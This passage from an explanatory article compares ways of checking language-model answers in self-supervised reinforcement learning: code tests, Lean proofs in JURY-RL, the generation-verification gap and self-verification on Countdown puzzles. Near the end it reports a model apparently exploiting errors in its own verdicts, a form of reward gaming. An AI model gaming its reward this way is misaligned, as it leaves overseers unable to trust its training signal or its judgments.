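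A program can run without errors and still be based on a misreading of the problem. For example, a program that calculates (17 × 24 − 9) × 12 repeats the left-to-right mistake and confirms the wrong answer, 4,788. The second model may well copy the misreading because its prompt includes the faulty solution.

Checks can help much more when the translation into code is simple. In puzzles about two people, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth, every statement becomes one short logical formula. Checking answers with a logic solver raised a small model's accuracy from 52.1 to 78.5 per cent, while plain majority voting lowered it to 48.6.

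For code, the natural check is to run the program on tests. He and colleagues cite Absolute Zero, a method that trains a model to program without human-written problems or solutions and gets its labels by executing code. But tests leave most inputs unchecked. A program that fails on 1 per cent of inputs passes 20 random tests 82 per cent of the time. Tests can also reflect a misunderstanding of the task, which is likely if the same model writes both the tests and the program.

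### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system described in *Nature* in 2025, learned from millions of problems that software had translated into formal statements. A confident tone or a popular answer doesn't affect Lean's result, but Lean checks only the formal statement, which may not match the original problem.

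*JURY-RL* translates the problem and the winning answer into Lean and searches for a proof. If it finds one, rollouts with that answer earn a reward. On the training problems, 84.5 per cent of the answers that passed were right, compared with 75.9 per cent for a language model acting as judge. Since Lean doesn't accept invalid proofs, the errors must come from earlier steps such as translation. For example, if the translation used the left-to-right reading of the arithmetic problem, there would be a valid proof that the answer is 4,788. The process also failed to confirm 12 per cent of right answers.

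When there is no proof of the most common answer, *JURY-RL* favours the next most common. In the example with four votes for 290, three for 300 and one for 4,788, the advantages become −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42, respectively. It therefore stops reinforcing 290 and makes 300 more likely. This update would have been a mistake if 290 had been right but hard to prove.

On average over nine benchmarks, *JURY-RL* scored 0.9 to 2.8 points higher than majority voting on three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and within 0.4 points of training with gold rewards. One control run makes these gains hard to interpret. It rewarded the majority answer whether or not a proof existed, so by the paper's formula its rewards were identical to those of majority voting. But with Qwen2.5-7B it scored 34.2 per cent, against 41.4 for majority voting. Unless the two runs differed otherwise, chance alone can produce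 a difference of seven points, perhaps by changing when a run collapses.

### The generation-verification gap

All these checks work best when judging an answer is easier than finding it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, express this as the generation-verification gap. Let *J*(*f*) be the accuracy of a model *f*, and let $f_g$ be the distribution of its responses after a verifier *g* has reweighted them, for instance by discarding those with low scores. Then

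$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f)$$

Suppose 40 per cent of a model's responses to a problem are right, and the verifier approves 70 per cent of the right responses and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 61 per cent of the approved responses are right, so the gap between approved responses and all responses is 21 points. The gap is zero if the verifier approves right and wrong responses equally often.

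A majority vote is also a verifier in this sense, because it keeps only the responses with the most common answer. Its gap is the difference between majority accuracy and single-sample accuracy, which was about 20 points for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

Song and colleagues mostly measured how well models judge their own answers. On factual questions, Qwen2 models with up to 72 billion parameters had gaps below one point, although the largest answered 41 per cent correctly. Seeing a proposed answer does little to help a model that never learned the fact. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, self-checking raised the largest model's accuracy from 8.8 to 25.8 per cent, but the smaller models gained almost nothing. A task that is easy to check in principle can therefore still be too hard for a particular model to check.

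The gap also shrinks over repeated rounds of self-training. When Song and colleagues trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on answers the models themselves had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models also became less likely to produce at least one right answer in many attempts. For the two smaller models, the first round raised accuracy by more than the gap, and Song and colleagues traced the excess to better formatting.

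### Is a model's check of its own answer outside information?

In a Countdown puzzle, the solver combines a few given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. A short calculation is enough to check an expression, but finding one requires search. In experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 4,000 such puzzles. Each model wrote an expression and was then prompted again to judge whether it was correct. That judgment served as the reward. On 1,000 other puzzles, both models were more accurate than when trained with average log-probability as the reward.

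Reward accuracy dipped near step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50 per cent, while the share of correct expressions kept rising. He and colleagues interpret the dip as the model exploiting errors in its own verdicts, and the recovery as a sign that it was learning to solve the puzzles. The rising share of correct expressions supports the claim that it was learning, but the recovery doesn't show that the model became a better judge. If it approved nearly everything, reward accuracy would rise as more of its expressions became correct.

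The method's success also depended on the starting model. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B learned with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60 per cent to more than 80.

In self-verification, the model itself produces the verdict, although He and colleagues present the method as an example of an external reward. The puzzle states the target, and the model learned the necessary arithmetic in pretraining, so self-checking can use knowledge that a majority vote misses. But it can't correct a mistake that the model also makes when checking. As in CoVerRL, training changes the solver and the checker together. A short program that evaluates the expression would be an outside check, because its verdicts don't change as the model trains.
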